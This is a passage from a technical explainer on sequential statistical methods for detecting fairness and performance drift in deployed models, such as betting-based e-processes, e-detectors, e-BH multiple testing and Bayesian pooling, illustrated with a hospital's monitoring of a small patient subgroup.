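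An auditor who runs out of time or money before the alarm sounds can draw a random number *U* between 0 and 1 and reject the null hypothesis if her wealth is at least *U*/α. With a wealth of 8 and α at 5%, this gives a 40% chance of rejection. The overall false-alarm guarantee still holds, provided she does this only once and then stops collecting data. A regulator might find it hard to defend a verdict that depended on a random draw.

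### Tolerances, sampling and drift

The same approach works with a tolerance ε. Chugg and colleagues split the initial wealth between two games, one for each direction of the gap, with these multipliers:

1 + λ(*Y*_A − *Y*_B − ε) and 1 + λ(*Y*_B − *Y*_A − ε)

Each game starts with a wealth of 1, and the test rejects if the wealth in either game reaches 2/α, which is 40 at the 5% level. The bound on the time to an alarm now scales with 1/(Δ − ε)², where Δ is the true gap and ε is the tolerance, as the required sample size does in a fixed-sample test. A hospital concerned only about B needs only the first game and can keep the boundary at 20.

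The range that Chugg and colleagues give for λ includes negative values, which should be excluded in games with a tolerance. A gambler with a negative λ profits when the gap is *smaller* than the tolerance. With no gap, a tolerance of 10 points and a λ of −½, her wealth would grow by an average of 5% per pair, and the test would eventually flag a fair model.

Auditors often work with data collected for another purpose, so some kinds of patients may be over-represented. Chugg and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each result by a weight ω, which is that kind of patient's share of the population divided by their share of the sample. If patients from one district appear half as often as they should, their weight is 2. Large weights could make the gambler lose more than she has, so the method multiplies every bet by a factor *L*, equal to 1 divided by twice the largest weight. The bound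 on the time to an alarm grows with 1/*L*², so doubling the largest weight roughly quadruples the bound. If the auditor knows the population shares only to within some limit of error, the test is still valid but takes even longer.

The model's performance may also change during the audit. The null hypothesis allows this as long as performance changes together in the two groups, because the bets then stay fair. If performance diverges between the groups and stays apart, the bettor's wealth eventually grows. A gap that opens and soon closes may go undetected.

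### The benchmark comparison

Chugg and colleagues tried the method on three public datasets about credit card defaults, health insurance and the US census. They trained ordinary models that violated equal opportunity, by about 3 percentage points on the credit data and 6 on the insurance data, and fed the predictions to the tests in sequence. They compared the method with permutation tests, which shuffle the group labels repeatedly to see how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the real one.

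The permutation tests ran in two ways, both after every batch of a set size. The first used the same significance level each time, as a careless auditor might. It was occasionally faster than the betting test, but only at settings where it falsely flagged fair models more than half the time. The second, which halved the level with every batch to keep the total chance of a false alarm below α, was slower than the betting test. The betting test kept its false alarm rate below the chosen level throughout and was almost always the fastest at any given rate of false alarms.

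The result is good evidence against uncorrected repeated testing, but weaker evidence that betting beats a well-designed alternative. Halving the significance level each time is a harsh correction that reduces a 5% level to 0.005% by the tenth batch. Chugg and colleagues did not compare betting with group sequential tests or other sequential methods in this experiment.

In another trial on the census data, they used a fair model for the first 400 steps and then switched to an unfair one. All the tests took longer to detect the unfairness, but betting kept its advantage over the corrected permutation tests. However, 400 steps is a short history for a deployed model, and betting takes longer to detect a change the longer the model has been fair.

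### How a quiet period drains the wealth

While the model works normally, the gambler's *average* wealth stays at 1, but only because a few very lucky runs make up for many losing ones. In a typical run her wealth shrinks, just as the running total sank in Wald's test without a lower boundary, and after a normal year she has about 0.002 left.

If the missed-case rate then rises to 30%, she needs about 325 cases, or 16 months, to reach 20. It would have taken five months if the rate had been that high from the start. If the rise came after five normal years, reaching 20 would take another five years.

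In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) describe the same weakness in tests for deciding when to retrain a model. They trained models to predict the quality of white wines, monitored them on 1,000 more white wines and then switched to reds. When the model was a neural network, a single bet with a boundary of 100 took a median of 55 red wines to detect the switch. A Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which keeps starting new bets, took 51 with a boundary of 1,000,000. The single bet was no faster, despite a boundary 10,000 times lower, because it had lost so much during the white wines.

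### Restarts and e-detectors

Suppose a gambler holds back some of her initial wealth so that she can start a new bet each month, and gives the bet for month *m* a share of 1/[*m*(*m* + 1)]. The shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to 1, so her total wealth is still an e-process and the 5% lifetime guarantee holds. A bet that starts just as the model deteriorates has lost no money in the years before. But later bets start with less money, so they need stronger evidence to reach the boundary.

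The spacing of the restarts matters in a small group. If she used the same shares but started a new bet at every case, the bet that began after a year would get 1/58,000 of the wealth and take 25 months to raise the alarm. The original bet would raise it sooner, even after its losses.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, drop the lifetime guarantee and control the average run length instead. In effect, a new gambler arrives with a wealth of 1 at every case, and the monitor adds up what they all hold:

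M*ₜ* = L*ₜ* × (M*ₜ*₋₁ + 1)

Here L*ₜ* is the multiplier for the latest case, 1.5 for a miss or 0.875 for a catch. If the model misses the first patient and catches the second, M goes from 0 to 1.5 and then to 0.875 × 2.5, or about 2.2. This is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure in betting form. An e-detector is any such measure whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of cases so far. For an e-process, that limit stays at 1 instead of growing by 1 with each case.

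If the alarm goes off when M reaches 240, the expected number of cases before a false alarm is at least 240, which is one year of cases in group B. This guarantee is much tighter than the CUSUM's. The last case can multiply M by at most 1.5, so if the model misses exactly 20% of B's ill patients, the average run length is between 240 and about 360 cases. A CUSUM with the corresponding boundary had an average run length of about 11,000 cases, because it keeps only the most successful bet.

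The next table gives rough delays in detecting a rise from 20% to 30% in group B. The figures for the monthly bets are based only on the bet that starts when the change occurs, so the real delay is somewhat shorter.

| Quiet time before the change | One bet, never restarted | New bet every month | E-detector, boundary 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 months | 7 months | 3 months |
| 1 year | 16 months | 15 months | 3 months |
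| 5 years | 60 months | 20 months | 3 months |
| 10 years | 115 months | 22 months | 3 months |
| False alarms | At most a 5% chance, ever | At most a 5% chance, ever | At least a year apart on average |

The e-detector is fast partly because its boundary allows a false alarm every year or so. A boundary of 4,800 would reduce that to one every 20 years or more, but the delay would be about eight months. The delay would still not depend on how long the model had worked well.

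Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that this pattern is general. The delay of a single bet can grow in proportion to the time before the change. With suitable shares for the restarts, the delay grows only with the logarithm of that time, and no method with a lifetime guarantee can do better in the long run. In one of their simulations, restarts shortened the delay by a factor of about 350 for the changes that occurred latest.

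A CUSUM tuned by simulation, like the one for group B earlier, detects changes slightly sooner than the e-detector at a similar false-alarm rate. But simulation requires a good model of normal results. Shin and colleagues designed e-detectors for cases where no such model exists, or where normal results vary over time. They tracked the points difference in every game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, assuming only that it never exceeded 80 and averaged −1 or less before any improvement. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, the e-detector found an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned.

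### PITMonitor

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) applied restarts with a lifetime guarantee to calibration. Its tool, PITMonitor, is for models that assign probabilities to a range of possible outcomes, such as the length of a patient's hospital stay. For each patient, it calculates the probability the model gave to a stay no longer than the actual one. These values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is well calibrated, and cluster near 1 if it begins to underestimate stays.

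PITMonitor ranks each new value among all the earlier ones. As long as nothing changes, every rank is equally likely, so any pattern in the ranks is evidence of a change. The tool bets on the ranks that have come up most often, and it starts a new bet with every observation, using the shares described above. It needs no baseline period, but it will not raise an alarm for a model that was badly calibrated from the first day and stays that way.

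Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 observations before a change and 2,500 after. It raised a false alarm in 3.8% of them and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change that affected all cases and 189 for a gradual one. When the change began in one part of the data and spread in stages, the delay was 1,919 observations.

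This weakness matters for subgroup monitoring because a failure confined to group B affects only a tenth of the hospital's patients, so B needs its own monitor.

An older method called ADWIN, which compares recent results with earlier ones and adjusts the length of its window, did better on this benchmark. It was faster in all three tests, with delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations, and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. PITMonitor adds a guarantee that extends beyond the 2,500 observations of the quiet period. Some kind of guarantee is useful, because four other common detectors, run with their default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% of streams or more.

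PITMonitor also raises alarms when calibration improves, and it is slow to detect changes that come after a long stable period. It ranks new values against past ones, which gradually include values from after the change, so the signal fades if the alarm does not come soon enough.

*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) describes a more specialised calibration monitor, for credit-risk models, that also uses restarts. It takes the number of defaults in each month as given and tests only whether the model's scores still match which borrowers default. A recession that raises defaults among all borrowers should not by itself trigger an alarm, which avoids one of the problems with changing base rates.

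### Which guarantee to choose

The two guarantees cannot hold together in their usual forms, because a finite average run length means that a false alarm is certain to come eventually. A lifetime guarantee is stricter, since it keeps the chance of ever having a false alarm below 100%. Some runs then never end, which makes the average run length infinite.

A long average run length doesn't by itself prevent early false alarms. Suppose a monitor had a 90% chance of a false alarm at the first case and otherwise ran for 2,400 cases. Its average run length would be about 240, yet it would be useless. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors can't behave this way. With a boundary of *b*, the chance of a false alarm within the first *t* cases is at most *t*/*b*. For group B's e-detector, the chance of a false alarm in the first month is at most 8%.

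A lifetime guarantee suits a one-off audit, because reporting that a lender or hospital treats a group unfairly is a serious accusation that an auditor usually makes only once. The audit ends with the alarm, and if the disparity was there from the start, no earlier period without it has weakened the evidence. The test by Chugg and colleagues suits such audits. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) does too, and tests the claim that a model performs acceptably in every subgroup above a minimum size.

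For a service that runs for years, a bound on the average run length is usually the better choice. The model's performance may change at any time, and the delay in detecting the change should not depend on how long the model has worked well. Shin and colleagues point out that with a lifetime guarantee the worst average delay has no upper limit. The guarantee also means much less if the hospital repairs the model and starts a new test after each alarm. Each test then has its own 5% chance of a false alarm, and staff care about how often false alarms occur.

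*Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists a third criterion, a middle course that limits the chance of a false alarm within a fixed period. If the hospital expects to replace the model after three years, the gambler can divide her wealth equally among 36 bets, one starting each month. A single bet must grow 720-fold to raise the alarm alone, which takes about 12 months after a rise to 30%, whenever the rise begins. If it begins in the last year, the alarm may come too late to be useful.

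The hospital can also use both guarantees for B, one for each of the boundaries suggested earlier. An e-detector can serve as the loose boundary that prompts a review of patient files, and a test with a lifetime guarantee can serve as the strict boundary for deciding whether to report a violation. The strict test may take several months longer, but the review will already have begun.

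## Watching many subgroups at once

The tests described so far follow one group at a time, and their guarantees cover one stream of results. A hospital that monitors ten subgroups on two measures has 20 streams. If the streams are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

When subgroups overlap, the chance of at least one false alarm in a round of tests changes, but the average remains one false alarm per round. If all 20 streams always moved together, false alarms would occur in only 5% of rounds, but all 20 alarms would then go off at once.

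Combining characteristics quickly increases the number of streams to monitor. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) divides patients by sex, four age bands and four racial or ethnic categories, which gives 32 combinations. Adding the broader groups that use only one or two of these characteristics brings the total to 74. A hospital tracking four measures for each group would run 296 tests per round and get about 15 false alarms at the 5% level.

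The groups also get smaller as their number grows. In one sample of 5,000 diabetes patients, 620 were women in the oldest age band, but only six of those women were Hispanic. A quarter of the sample's 32 groups had fewer than ten patients.

### Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of tests. For 20 tests and a total of 5%, each test is allowed a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. This keeps the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false alarm across all the tests, at or below 5%. The correction works however the tests are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

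The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate instead, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms raised. (If there are no alarms, the share counts as zero.) It uses p-values, where a p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no disparity. The hospital sorts the *K* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th smallest with

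*k* × α/*K*

It then finds the largest *k* that meets this limit and raises an alarm for every group up to that rank. With 20 tests and α at 10%, a single alarm needs a p-value of 0.5% or less, but five groups with p-values of 2.5% would all trigger alarms. Bonferroni at the same α would require 0.5% or less from each group, so it would raise no alarms.

Cherian and Candès (2023) use both kinds of control in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*. To certify that a model performs adequately for certain groups, they limit the chance of even one false certificate. To find groups with a disparity, they limit the false discovery rate, because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false assurance. By the same reasoning, the hospital could use Benjamini–Hochberg for alarms that prompt a review of patient files and Bonferroni for findings it reports to a regulator.

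A limit on the false discovery rate applies to the whole list of alarms. If a typical list held nine real alarms about large groups and one false alarm about group B, the rate would be 10%, even though every alarm about B was false.

### The same procedure for e-values

Repeated checks call for a version based on e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, such as the wealth of the gambler described earlier at the moment she stops. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, introduced this version, called e-BH. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th e-value is at least

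*K*/(α*k*)

Suppose the hospital splits A and B by sex and age into eight subgroups and accepts a false discovery rate of 10%. The *k*-th e-value must then be at least 80/*k*.

| Rank | Subgroup | E-value | Needed at this rank | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B, women 65 and over | 60 | 80 | No |
| 2 | B, men 65 and over | 45 | 40 | Yes |
| 3 | B, women under 65 | 22 | 26.7 | No |
| 4 | A, women 65 and over | 21 | 20 | Yes |
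| 5 | B, men under 65 | 12 | 16 | No |
| 6 | A, men 65 and over | 1.2 | 13.3 | No |
| 7 | A, women under 65 | 0.6 | 11.4 | No |
| 8 | A, men under 65 | 0.1 | 10 | No |

The fourth-ranked subgroup is the furthest down the ranking with enough evidence, so the top four all get an alarm, including the two that fell short of the threshold for their own rank. Bonferroni would require an e-value of 80 from each subgroup and raise no alarms. Without any correction, the threshold would be 10, and five subgroups would cross it.

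The groups' alarms depend on one another. If the fourth e-value were 19 instead of 21, the procedure would stop at rank 2, and the younger women in B would lose their alarm even though the evidence about them had not changed. Staff who see an alarm disappear in this way should not conclude that the model has recovered.

e-BH keeps the false discovery rate at or below α. If it raises *R* alarms, each alarm is 1/*R* of the total, and each flagged group has an e-value of at least *K*/(α*R*). A false alarm's share of the total is therefore at most α/*K* times that group's e-value. The e-value of a group with no disparity averages at most 1, so each such group adds at most α/*K* to the false discovery rate. There are at most *K* such groups, so the rate is at most α. Averages can be added even when the e-values are related, so the bound still holds when subgroups overlap.

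The original procedure for p-values lacks this protection. According to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025), some kinds of dependence can inflate its false discovery rate by a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of tests. With 100 subgroups, a nominal rate of 10% could be around 50% in the worst case. The inflation is often smaller in practice. Cherian and Candès prove that the procedure remains valid in large samples for overlapping groups if each result is a yes or no and the groups are compared with a known standard.

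The e-BH procedure is less sensitive than the original procedure. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that the actual false discovery rate of e-BH is often far below the target, so it misses disparities it could have reported. The original procedure is usually the better choice for a one-off audit with reliable p-values. In continuous monitoring, e-BH has the advantage that its evidence stays valid even when staff choose when to look.

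### What the corrections cost a small group

As calculated earlier, the hospital would need about ten months to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point fall in group B's true positive rate. If B is one of 20 groups and the hospital applies a Bonferroni correction, it would need about 18 months.

With the betting test, the correction raises the boundary from 20 to 400. Because the gambler's wealth grows by a roughly constant percentage per case, the average number of true cases needed to detect a missed-case rate of 30% doubles, from 106 to about 213. With 400 groups, it would rise only to about 320. The delay therefore grows slowly with the number of groups, but the extra cases take much longer to accumulate in a small group. Going from one group to 20 adds about five weeks to the delay in A and more than five months in B.

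If the model fails in many groups at once, e-BH shortens this delay. When nine other groups already have enough evidence, B needs an e-value of only 40, which takes about six and a half months to reach instead of almost 11. But if the model fails only in B, the threshold is the same as Bonferroni's.

The hospital can also divide the 5% unequally. If it gives B 1% and splits the remaining 4% among the other 19 groups, B's boundary falls from 400 to 100, and the average delay in B falls by almost two and a half months. The boundary for the others rises to 475, which delays an alarm about A by only two days. The hospital must fix these shares before it sees the results. Such a split seems to protect small groups with little added delay for the others, provided that only a few groups get the larger share.

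### Many groups over a long time

Limiting the share of alarms that are false is harder when monitoring never ends. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that if the average run length (the average wait for a false alarm when nothing has changed) is finite, a false alarm will eventually occur. If nothing has changed and staff stop at the first alarm to write their report, every change they report is false. The worst-case false discovery rate is therefore 100%, however long the average run length.

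They propose to limit the "error over patience", which is the error rate divided by the expected monitoring time. The method runs one e-detector per group and applies e-BH to their values. If the hospital updates its eight subgroups monthly, plans to report within three years and accepts a false discovery rate of 10%, it sets

α = 0.10/36

The boundary is then 8/α = 2,880 for a single group, or 720 for each group if four reach it together. The 10% limit holds no matter when staff report within the three years.

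The hospital could instead use e-processes, which keep the false discovery rate below 10% with no time limit. As with a single group, though, they are slower to detect changes that come late. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) explains that other methods that control the false discovery rate over time have the same drawback because their boundaries rise.

Both options require each group's evidence to remain valid given the data from all the groups. If this week's results in group A help predict next week's results in group B, a bet that is fair given B's record alone may be unfair given A's record as well.

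### Groups that nobody has named

A hospital can correct perfectly for the groups on its list and still miss a failure in a group it never thought to list. Suppose that half of the ill patients in A and in B are men, and that the model has these true positive rates:

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 84% | 76% | 80% |
| Group B | 62% | 98% | 80% |
| All | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Monitors for A, B, men and women would all show 80%, even though the model misses 38% of the ill men in B. Kearns and colleagues named this pattern "fairness gerrymandering" in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2017), after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party.

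Checking every possible combination soon becomes impractical. Kearns and colleagues proved that finding an unfairly treated group is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that predicts labels at least slightly better than chance. No known method always solves this problem efficiently, but according to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), ordinary machine-learning methods work well enough in practice. The hospital could train a simple model on its ill patients to predict which of them the main model will miss. If the simple model does better than chance on new patients, its rule describes a group that the main model misses unusually often.

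Their definition of fairness gives small groups less protection, because it multiplies each disparity by the size of the group. The men in B make up 10 of the hospital's 110 ill patients a month, so their 18-point shortfall counts as only 1.6 points. The weighting makes the search feasible with limited data, but a hospital that adopts it accepts larger gaps in smaller groups.

A search through hundreds of possible groups will also find some that have poor results by chance, and testing them on the same data would seem to confirm those results. Cherian and Candès recommend that the auditor split the data, using one part to find a manageable set of groups, for example with a decision tree, and the other part to test them.

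They applied their method to the COMPAS data, with about 50 groups defined by race, sex and age. They tested for groups with a false positive rate more than 5 percentage points above the average, and limited the false discovery rate to 10%. The test flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25. Among Black defendants, too, it traced the disparity to the younger ones, which an audit by race alone would not have shown. When they tested for low positive predictive values instead, the test flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

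In separate trials on census data, the false discovery rate stayed well below the 10% limit, even with only 100 people in the audit. This is partly because most groups whose disparity is within tolerance are some distance inside that tolerance rather than at its edge. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) applies the same procedure to p-values calculated differently.

### Testing whether any failing group exists

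With little data, it may be easier to show that the model fails for someone than to establish for whom. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, test for strong calibration, which means that predicted risks are accurate for every possible subgroup. The version that looks for underestimated risks has four steps:

1. Train several models on one part of the data to predict the main model's errors, meaning the outcome minus the predicted risk.
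2. Sort the remaining patients so that those with the largest predicted errors come first.
3. Go down the list and add up the actual errors beyond the tolerance, giving more weight to patients with larger predicted errors.
4. Compare the highest point of this sum with the peaks that occur by chance in simulated data where every risk is too low by exactly the tolerance.

This method runs a CUSUM along a list of patients instead of through time. If the model underestimates risk in one subgroup, the sum rises while the list passes through those patients and then levels off or falls. The position of the peak suggests how large the subgroup is. Training several error models reduces sensitivity only slightly, because the required evidence grows with the logarithm of the number of models.

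The test performed well on a model trained on the records of 250,000 patients at a public hospital in San Francisco to predict death within a year. With a tolerance of 2.5 percentage points and audits of up to 8,000 patients, it detected underestimated risks in 100% of repeated trials, far more often than the older tests. Follow-up plots suggested that the model underestimated risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. A significant test result does not identify this group, so a hospital should confirm the pattern on new patients before using it to monitor or restrict the model.

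### E-FairDrift

Some methods search for subgroups and then follow them over time. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) identifies subgroups during model training and tracks each one after deployment, which reveals changes that disappear in the overall average. *E-FairDrift* (ICML 2026) also controls false alarms.

The method forms candidate groups from cases that look alike on signals such as the model's confidence, its errors, its internal representation of each case or the explanations of its predictions, so it needs no list of sensitive groups. It then runs an e-process for each group, and e-BH turns the e-values into alarms whenever staff choose to report. When labels are scarce, the method selects cases for checking by a rule fixed before their outcomes are known, so that the selection does not bias the evidence.

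In simulated streams with a harmful change in a hidden subgroup, E-FairDrift detected 53% of medium-sized changes and 77% of large ones. It did much better than monitoring the model's overall performance and almost as well as a monitor that knew the hidden groups. Since knowing the groups would have helped only a little, E-FairDrift probably missed changes mainly because there was too little evidence about those groups.

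The evidence on false alarms is weaker. No method raised an alarm in 30 runs without any change, but the paper calls this a sanity check, not a validation of its 5% limit. If the real chance of a false alarm were 5%, 30 runs would still produce none about 21% of the time. Even a real rate of 9% would be compatible with the result. The claim that false alarms are controlled therefore depends on the proof for e-BH, which holds only if each group's e-process is valid.

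### Pooling evidence from similar groups

Corrections for multiple tests reduce false alarms but add no information about a small group. Pooling does, by using results from similar groups. A hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that the groups' true rates vary around a common mean μ with a standard deviation τ. If a group's observed rate is *Z*, with a standard error of σ, the pooled estimate is

μ + *w* × (*Z* − μ), where *w* = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

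Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls noisy estimates towards the mean. The weight *w* is close to 1 for a large group, so its estimate barely changes, and close to 0 for a very small one. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of *w*σ².

Take the month in which the model caught only 13 of B's 20 true cases, or 65%. Suppose that similar groups average 80% and that their true rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. The standard error for 20 cases is 8.9 points, so

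*w* = 0.05²/(0.05² + 0.089²) ≈ 0.24

The pooled estimate is 80 − 0.24 × 15, or about 76%. The model treats three quarters of the shortfall as chance.

The hospital can then base its alarm directly on the posterior probability, the probability of a gap beyond tolerance given the data and the model's assumptions:

P(gap > tolerance | data) ≥ *c*

If the standard is a true positive rate of 80% and the tolerance is 10 points, this is the probability that B's true rate is below 70%. The next table shows how this probability changes if B's observed rate stays at 65% as data accumulate.

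| Data from B | Weight on B's own result | Pooled estimate | Probability of a gap over 10 points | Same probability without pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 24% | 76% | 7% | 71% |
| 6 months | 65% | 70% | 47% | 91% |
| 12 months | 79% | 68% | 79% | 97% |

A team can set the cut-off *c* by comparing the harm of missing a real gap with the harm of an unnecessary investigation. If missing a real gap is four times as bad as an unnecessary file review, a review is worthwhile once the probability of a real gap reaches 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Under the pooled model, the probability is below 20% after the first month but above it by the sixth. If an unnecessary full inquiry did four times as much harm as a missed gap, the cut-off would be 80%, and the probability would still be just below that after a year of such results.

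Herlihy and colleagues use structured regression to predict each group's performance from its characteristics, rather than pulling every group towards one mean. The estimate for older Hispanic women can then draw on results for older patients, Hispanic patients and women. Their method uses the lasso, a form of regression that penalises large departures from the common average. With no penalty, it returns each group's raw result. They choose the penalty strength that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

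One test of structured regression used a model that predicted hospital readmission. The model's performance on about 74,000 admissions served as the truth, and repeated samples of 5,000 served as the evaluation data. Structured regression and two simpler shrinkage methods were much more accurate than the raw results, especially for groups of 25 patients or fewer. Confidence intervals from structured regression were up to 20% narrower than the standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should. A Bayesian method gave even narrower intervals, but they missed the true value too often.

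### When pooling hides a real difference

The table also shows the main objection to pooling. If B really is at 65%, the pooled estimate after one month is 11 points too high, and the hospital needs much longer to become confident that there is a problem. The less data a group has, the more its estimate depends on the assumption that groups are alike, and the harder that assumption is to check.

This effect appears in Herlihy and colleagues' own re-analysis of five commercial speech recognition systems, which made errors most often for Black men and least often for white women. Structured regression moved both groups' estimated error rates towards the average, so the systems appeared to make fewer errors for Black men than in the raw data. The shift was larger when they averaged each speaker's recordings first, because the data then consisted of 105 speakers instead of 4,282 recordings.

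They offer two checks. The regression includes a separate term for every combination of characteristics, so a group that really differs can depart from the pattern once it has enough data. A goodness-of-fit test can also show whether these terms improve the model. In the speech data by speaker, separate effects of race and sex explained the differences, and there was no clear evidence of an extra effect for particular combinations. They caution that such an effect could still exist.

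These checks are weakest for small groups. The test found no variation between groups in the readmission model's missed-case rate, but the intervals were so wide that Herlihy and colleagues considered the result inconclusive. In artificial data, the test detected a combined effect of age and race that they had built in, but it also reported such an effect in a dataset generated without one.

Another objection applies to basing an alarm on pooled estimates. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) argues that Bayesian estimates, though they may be more accurate than raw ones, do not permit the same statistical and ethical evaluation as a confidence interval. An alarm based on a posterior probability has no guaranteed false-alarm rate if the assumed spread between groups, τ, is wrong. Raising τ from 5 points to 10 would raise the posterior probability of an excessive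 gap after one month from 7% to 40%, enough to prompt the file review.

A hospital can reduce the risk by pooling only where it must. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* uses an ordinary test for large groups and Bayesian intervals for small ones. The Bayesian intervals converge to the ordinary ones as data accumulate. It would also be sensible to show staff the raw and pooled results side by side and to keep an unpooled chart for B. If B's raw and pooled results disagree for several months, B may be a real exception.

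### Alarms from incident reports

All these methods need outcomes for a representative set of people. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, instead use reports from people who believe that a system has harmed them. The method tests whether a group files more than its share of the reports. If μ₀ is the group's share of everyone who uses the system, and μ its share of the reports, the null hypothesis is

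μ ≤ β × μ₀

where β sets how much over-representation to allow. Group B makes up 10% of the hospital's patients, so with β at 1.5 the test looks for evidence that B's patients file more than 15% of complaints.

Each new report updates a separate bet for every group, with the multiplier

1 + λ(*X* − βμ₀)

Here *X* is 1 if the person belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet. A Bonferroni correction sets the boundary at the number of groups divided by α, which keeps the chance of ever wrongly flagging any group as over-represented below α.

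Over-representation shows greater harm only if the groups are about equally likely to report it. Dai and colleagues show that if a group files at most *b* times as many reports per harmful event as the population average, its risk of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. With β at 1.75 and *b* at 1.25, the risk is at least 40% above average. The method can also miss harm. If B's patients were twice as likely as others to suffer harm but half as likely to complain about it, their share of the complaints would look normal.

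The first trial applied the betting test to US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. It covered 29 groups by age and sex and used the reports in their original order, with α at 10% and β at 2. The test would have flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March 2021, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most at risk. The test might have found the pattern with less data than those studies, but Dai and colleagues chose myocarditis knowing that it had turned out to be a problem.

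In the second trial, they simulated complaints from about 183,000 people whom three large US lenders had refused a mortgage in 2019. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income. The test monitored 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. When applicants with healthier finances were more likely to complain, the betting test with β at 1.2 flagged its first group after 638 reports on average. That group's real risk of harm was on average 1.7 times that of the population. When applicants with worse finances were more likely to complain, the test stopped sooner, after 403 reports, and flagged groups with a slightly lower risk.

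The choice of β affected the delay much more. In the first of these scenarios, raising it from 1.2 to 1.8 increased the average wait from 638 reports to about 16,400. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low value and raising it later, which the guarantee permits. A quicker test based on a large-sample approximation was less reliable. In one setting it stopped after 271 reports on average, but the groups it flagged first had an actual risk only 5% above the population's.

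Small groups are at a disadvantage here too. When two groups are over-represented by the same factor, the test will probably find the larger one first, because more of the reports come from it.

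## What simulations found when monitors were put to the test

The guarantees above depend on conditions such as a correct baseline, independent cases and labels that arrive on time. In a simulation, researchers can break one of these conditions on purpose. They also know when the model got worse, so they can count every false alarm and missed change.

### Three cohorts and one boundary rule

Roy and colleagues tested the monitoring stage of KAISEN, their audit procedure, on synthetic patients with 16 diseases. They used the same program to generate three cohorts for each disease, changing only the random numbers it drew, for a total of 48 runs. In each run, a CUSUM chart tracked the equalized-odds gap between patients with commercial insurance and those with no insurance or Medicaid, the US public scheme for people with low incomes. This gap is the larger of the differences in true positive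 rate and false positive rate. Each batch of 1,200 patients added one value to the chart. The first eight batches set the baseline, and from the 20th onwards the model missed more ill patients in the disadvantaged group.

The boundary was a multiple of the gap's standard deviation during the baseline period.

| Boundary | Changes detected, of 48 | Average delay | False alarms | Runs with a false alarm |
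|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | 1,800 patients | 59 | 11 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | 3,000 patients | 27 | 5 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | 3,400 patients | 11 | 3 |

The delays exclude runs in which the chart never detected the change, so they understate the drawback of a high boundary. A high boundary still seems worthwhile. In a hospital with 1,000 patients a month, moving from the lowest boundary to the highest would cut false alarms from about one a year to one every five years, while adding less than two months to the average delay.

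But no single cohort matched this average. At six standard deviations, one cohort produced all 27 false alarms, in five of its 16 runs, and another accounted for seven of the eight missed changes. The cohort with the missed changes had the noisiest baseline, so the rule gave it the highest boundary. Seven of its 16 changes went undetected at all three settings. The cohort with the false alarms tended to start from a low baseline, so ordinary results later looked like a widening gap. A hospital that tuned its boundary on one of these cohorts would have had very different error rates in the others.

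Part of the trouble may be that eight batches are too few for a baseline. The gap had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points from batch to batch, so an average of eight has a standard error of about 1.8. The chart subtracts an allowance of only 0.5 points per batch. If the baseline is 3.6 points too low (two standard errors), the score climbs by about 3 points per batch even if the true gap hasn't changed. It then reaches the average boundary of 31 points after ten batches.

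Three cohorts are enough to show that a boundary can fail to transfer, but too few to estimate how often it will. The disadvantaged group made up about 30% of the patients, three times group B's share at the hospital, so a chart for group B would be even noisier.

### Gaps that the data could not settle

The same study compared the observed gap for each of 15 characteristics with the minimum detectable difference. For 12 of them the gap was smaller, so the audit had too little data to detect it reliably. The gap for age was 11 points, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of 33 points or more, and it found no significant gap in any of the 16 diseases. The gap for race was larger than the gap for food security (27 points against 19), but it was significant in only 11 diseases, while the food-security gap was significant in all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine ill patients,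 compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group.

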